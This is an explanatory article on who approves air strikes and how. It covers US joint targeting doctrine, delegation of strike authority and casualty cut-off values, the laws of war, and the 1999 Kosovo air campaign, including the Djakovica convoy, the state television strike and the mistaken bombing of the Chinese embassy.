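# Who approves air strikes, and how fast: delegated strike authority from Kosovo to AI-generated targets

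## How an air strike is chosen, checked and approved

Targeting is the military process of deciding what to attack and how. In a large air campaign it involves intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, planners, lawyers and aircrew, and someone with the necessary authority has to approve each strike. That person's rank has varied widely. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, presidents and prime ministers reviewed individual targets. In the war against the Islamic State (ISIS), which the United States and its partners began in 2014, officers far below that level approved strikes, some on targets that had only just appeared. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, software helped produce thousands of targets.

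The United States supplied most of the air power over Kosovo, in Iraq in 2003 and against ISIS, so this section starts with its procedure. The standard account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018), sets out a "joint targeting cycle" of six phases, which can overlap or run at the same time. A 2009 set of Joint Staff briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, already had the same six phases under slightly different names. Both documents describe how the work should be done, and practice did not always follow them.

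US forces use deliberate targeting for targets that staff have selected, studied and approved in advance. They use dynamic targeting, which has a shortened set of steps, for targets they find, or find again, too late for the planned cycle. The two differ in the time available, and *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. A building, for example, can be a dynamic target if it has been watched for weeks but becomes worth attacking only when a particular person walks in.

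### A planned strike on a fixed target

Suppose that an enemy army keeps artillery rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town, with a school two streets away.

**Phase 1, objectives and guidance,** begins before anyone has noticed the warehouse. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in the campaign, states what the campaign should achieve and which kinds of target matter most. The guidance also sets the criteria for identifying a target and for treating one as urgent, and names any subordinate who may validate targets or approve the target list in the commander's place. Delegation, which means giving a lower-ranking commander the power to approve strikes that previously went higher, can therefore be settled in writing long before the first target it applies to is found.

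**Phase 2, target development,** includes most of the checking. Analysts start with the system the target belongs to, here the rocket force with its launchers, crews, fuel and stores, and ask how losing one part would affect the rest. The warehouse is a less valuable target if the enemy has ample reserves elsewhere or could reopen it in two days. The specialists who do this work, called targeteers, open an electronic folder on the building and record its location, function and appearance, and later the exact aim points.

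The next step may be target vetting, in which intelligence agencies check that the target's file identifies and locates it correctly. The joint force's intelligence directorate coordinates the vetting with national bodies such as the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets imagery. According to the Joint Staff slides, the agencies examine the target's identity, position and function and the civilian buildings around it. They also consider what intelligence the United States would lose by destroying it, since an enemy radio station, for example, may be more useful to monitor than to bomb. They then vote and give advice.

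The Joint Chiefs of Staff call vetting optional. A commander asks for it when staff run a high risk of misdescribing a target, or when a site may serve both soldiers and civilians. Vetting every target, they argue, would overload the agencies and take analysts away from the risky cases. The commander does not have to follow the analysts' advice. An analyst can write that the army may have emptied the warehouse last month, and the commander may still order the strike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) leaves vetting entirely to the member nations.

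Target validation is a separate step, in which a validation board or similar body decides whether striking the target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, against whom and on whose approval military units may use force. The board can reject a correctly identified rocket store, for instance because the rules of engagement put its district off limits. A mistake in the target's file is more dangerous, because the board takes most of its facts from earlier work and will validate the wrong building even if its own reasoning is sound.

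**Phase 3, capabilities analysis,** matches a weapon to the target. Specialists work out which type of bomb and fuse would wreck the warehouse, and how many bombs it would take. For each weapon they propose, they also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a standard prediction of harm to civilians and civilian buildings. A delayed fuse, a different direction of attack or a shifted aimpoint may keep fragments away from the school.

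In **phase 4, the commander's decision,** the air, land and naval components nominate targets, and the air component usually merges the nominations into one ranked list. A coordination board, often under the deputy commander or the head of operations, reviews the list. The joint force commander, or a delegate, then approves, rejects or amends it. A draft may hold more targets than the available aircraft can strike, so planners draw a line on the list where they expect resources to run out. A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate in US forces, reviews both the choice of targets and the assignment of forces.

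Flying units receive the result as an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force, staff need 72 to 96 hours to prepare one, and about five orders are in progress at any time: one under assessment, one in execution, one in production and two at earlier stages of planning. Staff therefore spend days preparing a planned strike, often after weeks or months of earlier study, so the picture in the file is several days old when the aircraft takes off.

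In **phase 5, mission planning and execution,** the squadron checks coordinates, fuse settings and angles of impact, while staff check again whether the target is still accurately located and worth attacking. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, the commander must cancel or suspend the attack, even if the aircraft is already on its way.

**Phase 6, combat assessment,** covers the damage to the building, the weapon's performance, any collateral damage and whether to attack again. Its findings inform the guidance for the next round.

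### The lists

Before a bomb falls on the warehouse, the building moves through several lists, and each move reflects a decision someone has made about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the main lists as follows.

| List | Contents | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Possible targets that still await validation | Intelligence directorate |
| Joint target list | Validated targets free of special restrictions | Operations directorate |
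| Restricted target list | Validated targets with limits on how to attack them, such as a ban on cluster munitions | Operations directorate |
| Target nomination list | Validated targets that a component wants to strike in a given period | The nominating component |
| Joint integrated prioritised target list | The ranked list for that period | Joint force commander or delegate |
| No-strike list | Places under the protection of the law or the rules of engagement | Intelligence directorate |

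The no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as schools, hospitals and embassies. The 2009 Joint Staff slides divide these places into two categories. Category 1 covers diplomatic, religious, medical and educational sites, refugee and prisoner-of-war camps, the premises of non-governmental organisations, and dams and dikes. Category 2 covers housing, markets, public utilities, food stores and any facility whose function is unknown.

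A protected place, such as a school, may become a lawful target if the enemy moves a command post into it, but staff must have it taken off the list before it can be struck. Analysts can list only the places they have identified, so the list does not protect a clinic that opened last month in a private house or an embassy at an address missing from the database.

### A fleeting target

Suppose a drone operator watching the warehouse sees a truck leave with a long load under a tarpaulin. The load may be a rocket launcher, and in half an hour it may be hidden under a bridge. The planned cycle is too slow for this. However, the joint force commander may have declared launchers in advance to be time-sensitive targets, meaning that they need an immediate response because they are fleeting or dangerous. Only the joint force commander can make this designation, which means accepting a higher risk.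 Time-sensitive targets are easily confused with "sensitive" targets, which need review by the Defense Secretary or the President. A missile site close to a large number of civilians could be both.

The steps that follow are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, a sequence that officers often call the kill chain.

To *find* is to detect something that might be a target and compare it with the commander's priorities. Staff may then pursue it, leave it to deliberate targeting, discard it or add it to the no-strike list. To *fix* is to identify the object and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. This step requires positive identification, which the Joint Staff define as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. A long shape under a tarpaulin is not enough, because it could be a load of drainpipes. Staff also estimate how long the chance to strike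 will last. To *track* is to keep the truck in view. If the drone loses it among other trucks, the operators have to fix it again, and may have to find it again first.

The *target* step includes most of the checks, and the U.S. Air Force notes that it can be the longest. Staff in the operations centre check that striking the truck would comply with the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. They consult the no-strike and restricted lists, choose an aircraft and weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and make sure that no friendly forces are in the way. Then they ask for a decision. In the *engage* step, the crew must receive and understand the order before they strike, while everyone involved keeps watching for changes that would require calling off the attack. The *assess* step is a check of whether the weapon hit and whether a second attack is necessary.

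All this can be done in minutes. Staff save time mainly by working on several steps at once and by deciding beforehand what the priorities are, how much risk is acceptable and who can approve a strike. Equipment shortens the process further. A single armed drone may find, identify and strike a target, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that coordination and approval may then be much briefer.

Dynamic targeting still requires positive identification, validation, the no-strike check, the damage estimate and approval. The Air Force says dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of these steps, not their substance. But it acknowledges that with less time to plan, staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and the nearest aircraft may carry the wrong bomb. Those are the same adjustments that protected the school in the planned strike. The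 Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail, provided the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. The dynamic targeting sequence has no separate step for vetting by the national agencies.

So the checks still apply, but each rests on less evidence. For the warehouse, analysts could establish a pattern of life, a record of who uses a place and when, and learn when the children go home. For the truck, they have only what the drone has seen since the truck pulled out.

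Commanders decide how much of this loss to accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a major war against an enemy with weapons of mass destruction, in which a commander may accept more risk to civilians in order to respond quickly. In a limited operation, the same risk may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

### Who may approve a strike

Target engagement authority is the power to approve a given strike, or the person who holds that power. In the warehouse case, the joint force commander approves the list and the air component commander then passes the authority to the crews, who must follow their orders. In the truck case, a crew often has to wait for clearance from a controller or an operations centre. An air component commander who has received authority over time-sensitive targets may delegate it to the director of the air operations centre or the head of its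 combat operations division. The U.S. Air Force wants the authority held by whoever has the best information and a direct line to the crew.

Coalitions complicate approval. In Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Joint Staff, the rules of engagement depended on the aircraft's nationality. Two jets over the same house could therefore need approval under different rules.

A strike may also need higher approval if it is likely to cause diplomatic trouble, endanger the environment or, above all, kill civilians. For civilian deaths, US forces have used a casualty cut-off value (officially the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV), which is the number of expected deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority. If a campaign's rules set it at five for a certain general, the general may approve a strike expected to kill four civilians but must send up one expected to kill eight.

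The cut-off value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. An attack expected to kill two civilians to destroy one unimportant truck may be unlawful, even though it falls below the general's limit. An attack expected to kill eight may be lawful if it would stop a barrage on a city. With a cut-off of zero, every strike expected to kill civilians goes to someone more senior, who may still approve it. The last of five questions for planners in the 2009 Joint Staff slides covers both whether the expected harm is excessive for the military gain and whether the decision has to go to the next level of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that estimated casualties alone should not determine whether a strike is approved or referred upwards.

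The relevant number is an estimate made before the strike. If planners overlook a family in the house next door, the error hides the danger from the officer in charge and can also keep the file from reaching the senior commander who might have asked about that house.

### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules on air attack more fully than any other treaty. Three duties in Articles 51, 52 and 57 matter most.

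Distinction means that forces may direct attacks at military objectives but not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse meets both conditions while it holds rockets, but it may become a civilian object again if the army moves them out for good.

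Feasible precautions are the practical steps that Article 57 requires of those who plan and decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. A commander who must act within two minutes can verify less than one who can wait until evening, but a commander who could have waited without disadvantage has a weak excuse for not looking longer.

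Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no formula or number for deciding what is excessive.

Because "expected" and "anticipates" refer to the future, the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, not on what investigators found afterwards. NATO asks commanders to decide in good faith on that basis. It also requires a legal assessment before any engagement, because a target's being on a list does not make it lawful to attack. A high death toll therefore does not prove a violation, and a strike may have been reckless even if it killed nobody.

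The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so is not bound by it. It does accept much of the same law as custom, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. They use Article 52's definition of a military objective, but read it broadly to include objects that sustain the enemy's ability to wage war as well as those that directly serve the fighting.

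The United States has recorded other disagreements in NATO's own manuals. In *AJP-3.9* (2016), it declined to endorse a paragraph that included the rule about choosing the target least dangerous to civilians from several similar ones. In the 2021 edition, it rejected a presumption that an object normally in civilian use is civilian when there is doubt, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that combat does not always allow so much certainty. The Pentagon moved closer to its allies in July 2023, when it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. Doubt is common in dynamic targeting, so the rule for doubtful cases affects the truck far more than the warehouse.

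### More strikes, less time, lower rank

In discussions of air campaigns, "tempo" covers both the number of strikes in a period and the time available to decide each one. A rise in the number of strikes reduces scrutiny only if there are too few extra staff, or too little improvement in their tools, to handle the added work. For example, if a headquarters' targeting teams can work a combined 120 hours a day, they can spend an average of six hours on each strike at 20 strikes a day, but only three at 40. If the headquarters also doubles its teams, it can carry out 40 strikes and still spend six hours on each.

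The approver's rank does not determine how quickly a strike is approved. A president can approve one within minutes if an enemy leader will be in a known place only briefly, while a colonel with full authority may watch a house for a week before deciding. Delegation still tends to save time because nobody has to brief a distant headquarters and wait for its reply, which is partly why the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend it for urgent targets. A commander can use the time saved to strike sooner, strike more often or watch the same target for longer. Delegation also affects the judgement. The officer on the spot may know the street better, but may also have troops under fire a few hundred metres away and be less able to see how killing another family would affect the whole campaign.

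The figures air forces most readily publish are monthly totals of bombs or strikes, which measure only the first of these changes. To track the other two, a researcher needs to know when each request came in, when it was decided, and what post the deciding officer held.

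## Approval by capitals and commanders in the Kosovo air war of 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, where they were driving ethnic Albanians from their homes. The campaign lasted 78 days and was the largest combat operation in the alliance's history. Officials and commanders have described in some detail who approved which kinds of target, but have said much less about how long approval took.

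### Two chains of command

Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Congress the official US account of the war. Cohen and Shelton (2000) describe a NATO chain of command that began with the North Atlantic Council, on which all 19 members sat. The council authorised the secretary general, Javier Solana, to start and stop air strikes and to set their scale. Orders then went to General Wesley Clark, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, Admiral James Ellis, who commanded NATO forces in southern Europe, and Lieutenant General Michael Short, the air commander.

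A separate US chain of command ran from the President and the Defense Secretary through the same three officers, who also held American posts. Ellis's American task force was responsible for all NATO targeting, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Cohen and Shelton thought that NATO's command structure had worked well, but that the parallel US and NATO chains had complicated planning and unity of command.

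When the task force nominated a target that Clark had the authority to approve, lawyers in the field reviewed it for him. The legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's general counsel examined in detail any target that met the criteria for approval in Washington. Cohen testified that President Clinton reviewed target lists and recommendations but did not pick the targets himself. His testimony appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo*, a November 1999 study for the US Senate.

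Allied governments also wanted to see individual fixed targets, so they could judge the danger to civilians and the political risk. Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, recalled that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin made the decisions on fixed targets. In Britain, lawyers checked that every target was military, according to a New York Times report cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*.

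Even after the leaders had approved the depot, a government could refuse to let its own aircraft bomb it. Each day Short sent out the air tasking order and waited while the participating nations consulted their capitals. Some replied that their lawyers did not consider a target a valid military objective. Short gave the target to a country with a less restrictive view of the law if the refusal came early, and cancelled the strike if it came after take-off. US bombers and strike aircraft based in Britain also needed British approval for their targets.

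Short said that France vetoed targets for the whole alliance, including one he called the "Rock-and-roll Bridge". But in the later weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service, governments seem to have vetoed mainly sensitive targets assigned to their own pilots. They sometimes asked urgently for a strike to be postponed or dropped, and commanders usually agreed.

The approval process was much shorter for mobile targets. Short could attack tanks and armoured personnel carriers whenever he thought it appropriate, without asking the capitals to approve each target.

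### From single targets to whole classes

NATO's governments expected a short war. Before it began, they approved only about 50 targets, most of them air defences, and expected to strike them within two days. They approved none in downtown Belgrade, to avoid appearing to wage war on the Yugoslav people. By the end of the first day, NATO had hit 53 targets, according to Human Rights Watch's investigation of the bombing. That was about as many as its governments had approved for the whole opening operation, and Milosevic had not given in.

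Cohen later told Congress that "soon after the conflict began" NATO delegated approval of entire classes of targets to its military commanders. The capitals and other political authorities still reviewed targets in downtown Belgrade, in Montenegro (Serbia's smaller partner in the Yugoslav federation), and wherever civilian casualties were likely to be high.

GAO describes a narrower delegation, in which commanders, even at the end of the war, could approve fixed targets only if they were military and the expected collateral damage was low. The two accounts are compatible, since a large class of targets can still exclude most of those that commanders most want to hit. Cohen does not date the change more precisely than "soon."

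At a summit in Washington on 23 April, a month into the war, alliance leaders widened the types of target to include military-industrial infrastructure, news media and other "strategic" targets, so planners developed new target classes. Member states sent more aircraft, and bombing increased from about eight hours a day to around the clock. According to Cohen and Shelton, sorties (individual flights by one aircraft) rose from just over 200 a day at the start to more than 1,000 a day by the end. The total was about 38,000, of which NATO counted 10,808 as attack sorties.

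By June NATO had attacked more than 900 targets, about 18 times as many as its governments had approved at the start. One target can contain several aimpoints, such as the separate buildings of a factory. Cohen and Shelton count roughly 7,600 aimpoints at fixed sites, plus just over 3,400 "flex" targets, to which the operations centre redirected aircraft at short notice. This was an early form of large-scale dynamic targeting. Short's command decided on strikes against flex targets that were vehicles or units in the field.

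Approval times are far harder to establish. Short complained that some capitals answered after the aircraft had left, but he did not say how long approval usually took. The best evidence on timing comes from the attack on the Djakovica convoy, a mobile target, where pilots and controllers took between a few minutes and about 40 minutes.

### What political review cost

Short had expected to brief the President on categories of target and then choose the individual targets himself. He thought the way to win was to pressure Milosevic and the people around him, and that bombing the Yugoslav army in Kosovo did little to achieve that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War—the Short Version* (2010) quotes him saying he would have "gone for the head of the snake on the first night". He called the outcome "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

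GAO heard similar complaints from other US officers. One would have immediately destroyed the bridges across the Danube and hit five or six headquarters in downtown Belgrade. Officers also objected that governments approved targets one at a time and at irregular intervals. An air force that wants to cut off a city's electricity and communications on the same night needs approval for all the relevant targets at once, and a veto on two or three can make the plan unworkable. Many US participants believed these restrictions had lengthened the war, increased the damage to Yugoslavia and exposed aircrews to more danger.

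Short proposed that leaders approve whole sets of targets, such as power grids or command posts, and name any individual sites they wanted spared. The delegation by class that Cohen described worked in much the same way. Short and the capitals disagreed mainly about which targets the delegated classes should include. Short wanted to hit central Belgrade early, but the capitals had kept the power to approve strikes there.

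Short also argued that rules meant to protect civilians endangered his crews. After a daylight attack on a bridge near Nis with about 20 civilians on or near it, NATO's leadership told him to bomb bridges only between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., and never on weekends, holidays or market days. Short thought Milosevic would notice the pattern within 48 hours and defend the bridges only during those five hours. He estimated that this multiplied the risk to crews by three, four or five, but gave no supporting figures. NATO lost no aircrew in combat during the war.

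Human Rights Watch's full report on civilian deaths, *Kosovo*, traces the same rule to a midday attack on a bridge at Varvarin on 30 May. If that is right, the rule applied only in the last days of the campaign. The organisation found no evidence that the bridge had to be bombed by day, since the attack was not aimed at military traffic. An attack on a bridge can usually wait until night, so the restriction caused less delay than it would have for a moving column.

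### What it bought

The strongest argument for political review is that NATO could not have fought without its members' consent. Cohen and Shelton denied that the United States could have carried out the operation alone, because it relied on allied airfields, airspace and logistics. The German and Italian governments were urging restraint, and Greece supported the war despite vigorous public opposition. Clark said that the alliance's cohesion mattered more than any single target. GAO reports the officers' complaints at length but acknowledges that the members stayed united "perhaps because of" the departures from US military doctrine.

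Nobody can test Short's claim that a heavier opening would have ended the war sooner. The Congressional Research Service thought bombing under looser restrictions would probably have done more damage earlier, but that whether this would have ended the war in under 78 days "will never be known for certain". Milosevic's reasons for giving in were also unclear, but may have included the bombing, the prospect of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support.

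The effect of slower bombing on civilians is uncertain too. Restraint protected people near the targets, most directly in Serbia. But Yugoslav forces kept expelling and killing Kosovo Albanians during the war, so if review did prolong the war, it exposed the people NATO had intervened to protect to more of this violence.

There is better evidence that particular orders from above reduced the danger to civilians. On 7 May cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, killed civilians in Nis. Senior Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that, within days, the White House ordered US forces to stop using them. The organisation attributes 90 to 150 deaths during the war to cluster bombs, and the last fatal incident it confirmed was on 13 May. British aircraft continued to drop them into June.

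Political review did not reliably catch mistakes. It failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and political leaders agreed to the attack on Serbian state television, which may have killed more than a dozen people.

### Counting the dead

Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 incidents in which NATO bombs killed civilians, and estimated that 488 to 527 died. During the war its researchers, William Arkin and Bogdan Ivanisevic, built a chronological database from military statements, Yugoslav media and internet reports. In August 1999 they spent 20 days in Serbia and Montenegro, interviewing witnesses and inspecting more than 250 sites, including 42 of the 90 incident sites. They checked Yugoslav government records against their findings and dropped eight reported incidents, either because they could not verify them or because the dead appeared to be soldiers or paramilitary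 police. In 69 of the 90 incidents they knew the number and names of all the victims.

Official figures differed widely from these. US officials spoke of only 20 to 30 incidents of unintended damage. Yugoslav officials gave death tolls from 1,200 to 5,700, although one official said the higher numbers covered a longer period and included other causes of death. General Joseph Ralston, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, estimated fewer than 1,500 deaths, a ceiling about three times the number Human Rights Watch could confirm. The Human Rights Watch count may be incomplete, but it is the best documented of these figures because it is based on named victims and visits to the sites.

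Twelve incidents accounted for almost two-thirds of the deaths. Kosovo had about a third of the incidents but more than half of the deaths, and attacks on convoys or on supposed military forces in the field were the deadliest kind. The capitals did not review those targets one by one, but political review might not have saved the victims. Moving vehicles are harder to identify than buildings, pilots were flying high to avoid Yugoslav air defences, and refugees were using the same roads as the army.

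Human Rights Watch also concluded that civilian deaths were "not necessarily related to the pace or intensity of the war". Fatal incidents peaked in the last three days of May, when the attacks were most intense, but the number of incidents per strike seems to have stayed fairly constant throughout the war. Human Rights Watch blamed the deaths on choices of target and weapon, human error and technical faults.

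The finding suggests that the average strike did not become more dangerous as the pace rose, although at a constant rate, twice as many strikes would still cause about twice as many fatal incidents. Even the conclusion about danger is uncertain, because most of the extra bombs in late May fell on western and southern Kosovo, which was largely depopulated by then, so strikes elsewhere could have become riskier without raising the average.

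### The tribunal's review

On 14 May 1999, while the bombing continued, the prosecutor of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set up a committee to advise whether to investigate NATO. The committee, which reported in 2000, considered whether there was enough credible evidence of a crime to justify an investigation. This was a narrower question than whether NATO had broken the law, because an unlawful attack is a crime only if the person responsible acted intentionally or recklessly, not through simple negligence.

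The committee described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which means to use. To assess proportionality, the committee asked what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided.

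It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate. This reasoning is based on the rate of failure, so it would allow more failures in a larger campaign.

**The Grdelica train.** On 12 April a US aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia just as a passenger train was crossing. At least ten people died. Clark said that the crew member guiding the first bomb saw the train less than a second before impact. Ekkehard Wenz, a German researcher, concluded from the cockpit video that the crew had considerably longer. The committee said that even by his estimate the crew member probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, while flying at high speed and doing several things at once. It found no basis for investigating the first bomb.

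The second bomb was harder to excuse than the first. Knowing they had hit a train, the crew circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud covered the target and the train had slid forward, so the bomb struck it again. Committee members disagreed about whether this was reckless, but all agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. The crew had only a few seconds to react before the first impact, but that does not explain the second attack, since the bridge was a fixed target and NATO could have come back to it later.

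**The Djakovica convoy.** Two days later NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing about 70 to 75 civilians and injuring around 100. Pilots had seen villages burning and believed they were attacking the forces responsible. The committee found the facts hard to establish but reconstructed the main events as follows.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | A pilot sees three dark green vehicles near a burning house |
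| 11:10 | An F-16 bombs the lead vehicle |
| 11:35 | A second F-16 arrives and examines the area |
| 11:48 | A further bomb falls |
| 12:16 | A third aircraft verifies a large convoy as military |
| 12:19 | Bombs fall on that convoy |
| 12:35 to 12:45 | The first F-16 returns and drops three more bombs |
| 12:40 | Someone questions whether Serb forces travel in convoys of this size |
| 13:00 | An order suspends attacks until the target can be verified |

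Bombs fell three minutes after the last verification. NATO said the vehicles had looked military to the naked eye from 15,000 feet, although the cockpit video showed what looked like tractors. Short watched the recording five times before he was sure they were tractors, and he defended the pilot as a man under fire with one chance to identify his target. Several crews and their controllers, however, had more than an hour and a half between the first bomb and the last.

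The committee thought that the crews could have benefited from an early look from lower altitude, but found that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face criminal charges. It took into account that the attack stopped once the crews suspected that civilians were present. Human Rights Watch judged NATO's precautions insufficient. NATO afterwards told pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones, and Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the alliance had recognised its failure.

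At 2:20 a.m. on 23 April, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state radio and television in central Belgrade. Estimates of the dead range from 10 to 17. Unlike the attack on the convoy, this was a planned strike on a fixed target, in the area where the capitals had reserved approval for themselves. Clark later said that NATO had known broadcasts would continue by other means but thought the strike was a good move, and that "the political leadership agreed with us". Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours.

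NATO argued that the station was part of the network through which Yugoslavia commanded its forces, and that its propaganda kept Milosevic in power. The committee accepted the first justification as lawful if true. It doubted that propaganda alone could make the building a military objective, but treated stopping it as a secondary aim. It then weighed the deaths against the benefit of attacking the whole communications network, rather than the benefit of taking one station off the air for a few hours, and found them high but not "clearly disproportionate".

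Human Rights Watch saw no evidence that the headquarters contributed directly to the military effort, and judged that the risk to civilians far outweighed any benefit. It also reported that the US and French governments had disagreed over whether the target was lawful. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) accused NATO of broader violations of the laws of war. NATO officials had reportedly told Amnesty that they gave no specific warning of the attack because a warning would have endangered the pilots. But some Western journalists had apparently been told to stay away, and the committee thought the Yugoslav authorities might share responsibility for not evacuating the building.

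The committee considered both organisations' reports before it finished its work. It disagreed with them partly because they applied different standards. Human Rights Watch found that NATO had violated the law but found no evidence of war crimes, and it called for an independent commission with access to confidential information. The committee recommended no investigation of any incident, judging that either the law was unclear or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence for the kind of charges the tribunal would bring.

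It based that view on documents, most of them public, and generally assumed that NATO's press statements were honest. It interviewed nobody who had directed or flown the strikes. When the prosecutor's office sent NATO questions about particular incidents, NATO took three months to reply and addressed none of them specifically.

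## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, a US B-2 stealth bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, a district of the Yugoslav capital. The crew believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a state agency that imported and exported arms. The attack killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying.

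The crew bombed the building they had orders to hit, but planners had settled on the wrong coordinates weeks earlier. In June the US under secretary of state, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing to explain the mistake. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, described three failures: an officer located the target by an unsuitable method, the databases listed the embassy at an old address, and no review caught either mistake.

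### The CIA's only nomination

CIA officers, who had little practice at choosing targets, began considering the directorate in March. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress in July that the directorate was the only target the CIA nominated during the war (Zakaria 1999, *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit*, Reuters).

In April 2000, a New York Times investigation traced the target's nomination to the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The office had no expertise in targeting or the Balkans, although the CIA had a separate targeting unit. The media-watch group FAIR summarised the investigation in *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*.

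The agency also ran a Balkan Task Force, which advised military planners on what to bomb and what to avoid. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), its analysts followed an electronic discussion of the directorate but did not take part, because they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake.

### From an address to coordinates

The CIA had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, which was probably correct, but a satellite-guided bomb needs geographic coordinates. In mid-April, an intelligence officer in Washington looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a 1997 US government map. None of them marked the directorate, and the government map had no street numbers.

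The officer therefore estimated where number 2 should be. He took three landmarks whose addresses he knew, the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. He drew parallel lines on the map from the landmarks to the boulevard, and assumed that each line met the boulevard at the same street number as its landmark. From those points he worked out which building was number 2.

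The ICTY committee identified the techniques as "intersection" and "resection", which soldiers use to find the rough position of a distant or inaccessible object. They work for hills and towers because lines of sight are straight, but house numbers depend on local habit. Someone who knows that 40 Oak Street is beside the station can find 40 Elm Street, one road over, only if both streets are numbered from the same end and with the same spacing. The officer also had to assume that odd and even numbers were on the same sides of both streets. Pickering said several of these assumptions were wrong.

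Even with regular numbering, the method would have given only an approximate position, and in a city a small error can lead to the wrong building. The directorate was about 300 metres from the building he chose. Tenet later said nobody should have used such an imprecise technique to pick a bombing target, according to the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*.

### How the estimate gained authority

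The New York Times reported that the officer then downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in on his own initiative and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The form ended up "appearing to be a more advanced proposal than it was". Coordinates on a form look equally exact whether they come from a survey or from pencil lines on a street map.

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre testified at the same hearing as Tenet. He thought this was the larger failure, because the target folder gave later reviewers no sign of how the analyst had found the building (Hamre 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He believed senior officers would have questioned the location if they had known. They had no particular reason to ask, since the locations they received were usually right, and the identification, in Pickering's phrase,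 "took on the mantle of fact".

### Why the checks failed

Analysts studied satellite images of the building and its surroundings and saw no flag, seal or other sign of an embassy, though a visitor on foot would have seen a bronze plaque and a large Chinese flag. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), intelligence officials said the site had a building of five or six storeys and a lower one like a warehouse, which fitted their idea of a procurement headquarters. One intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have realised the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government office. Hamre was more forgiving, saying that city office blocks look much alike from above, unlike oil refineries, which are easy to recognise.

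The no-strike list covered every embassy in Belgrade, but the databases still placed the Chinese embassy in Old Belgrade, which it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the telephone book. Three days after the bombing, intelligence officials said they had found no report of the move. By June, investigators had found a 1997 report with the correct address, which nobody had entered in the databases. Pickering explained that the agencies gave database maintenance a low priority, and gave protected places less attention than military targets, which could endanger US forces.

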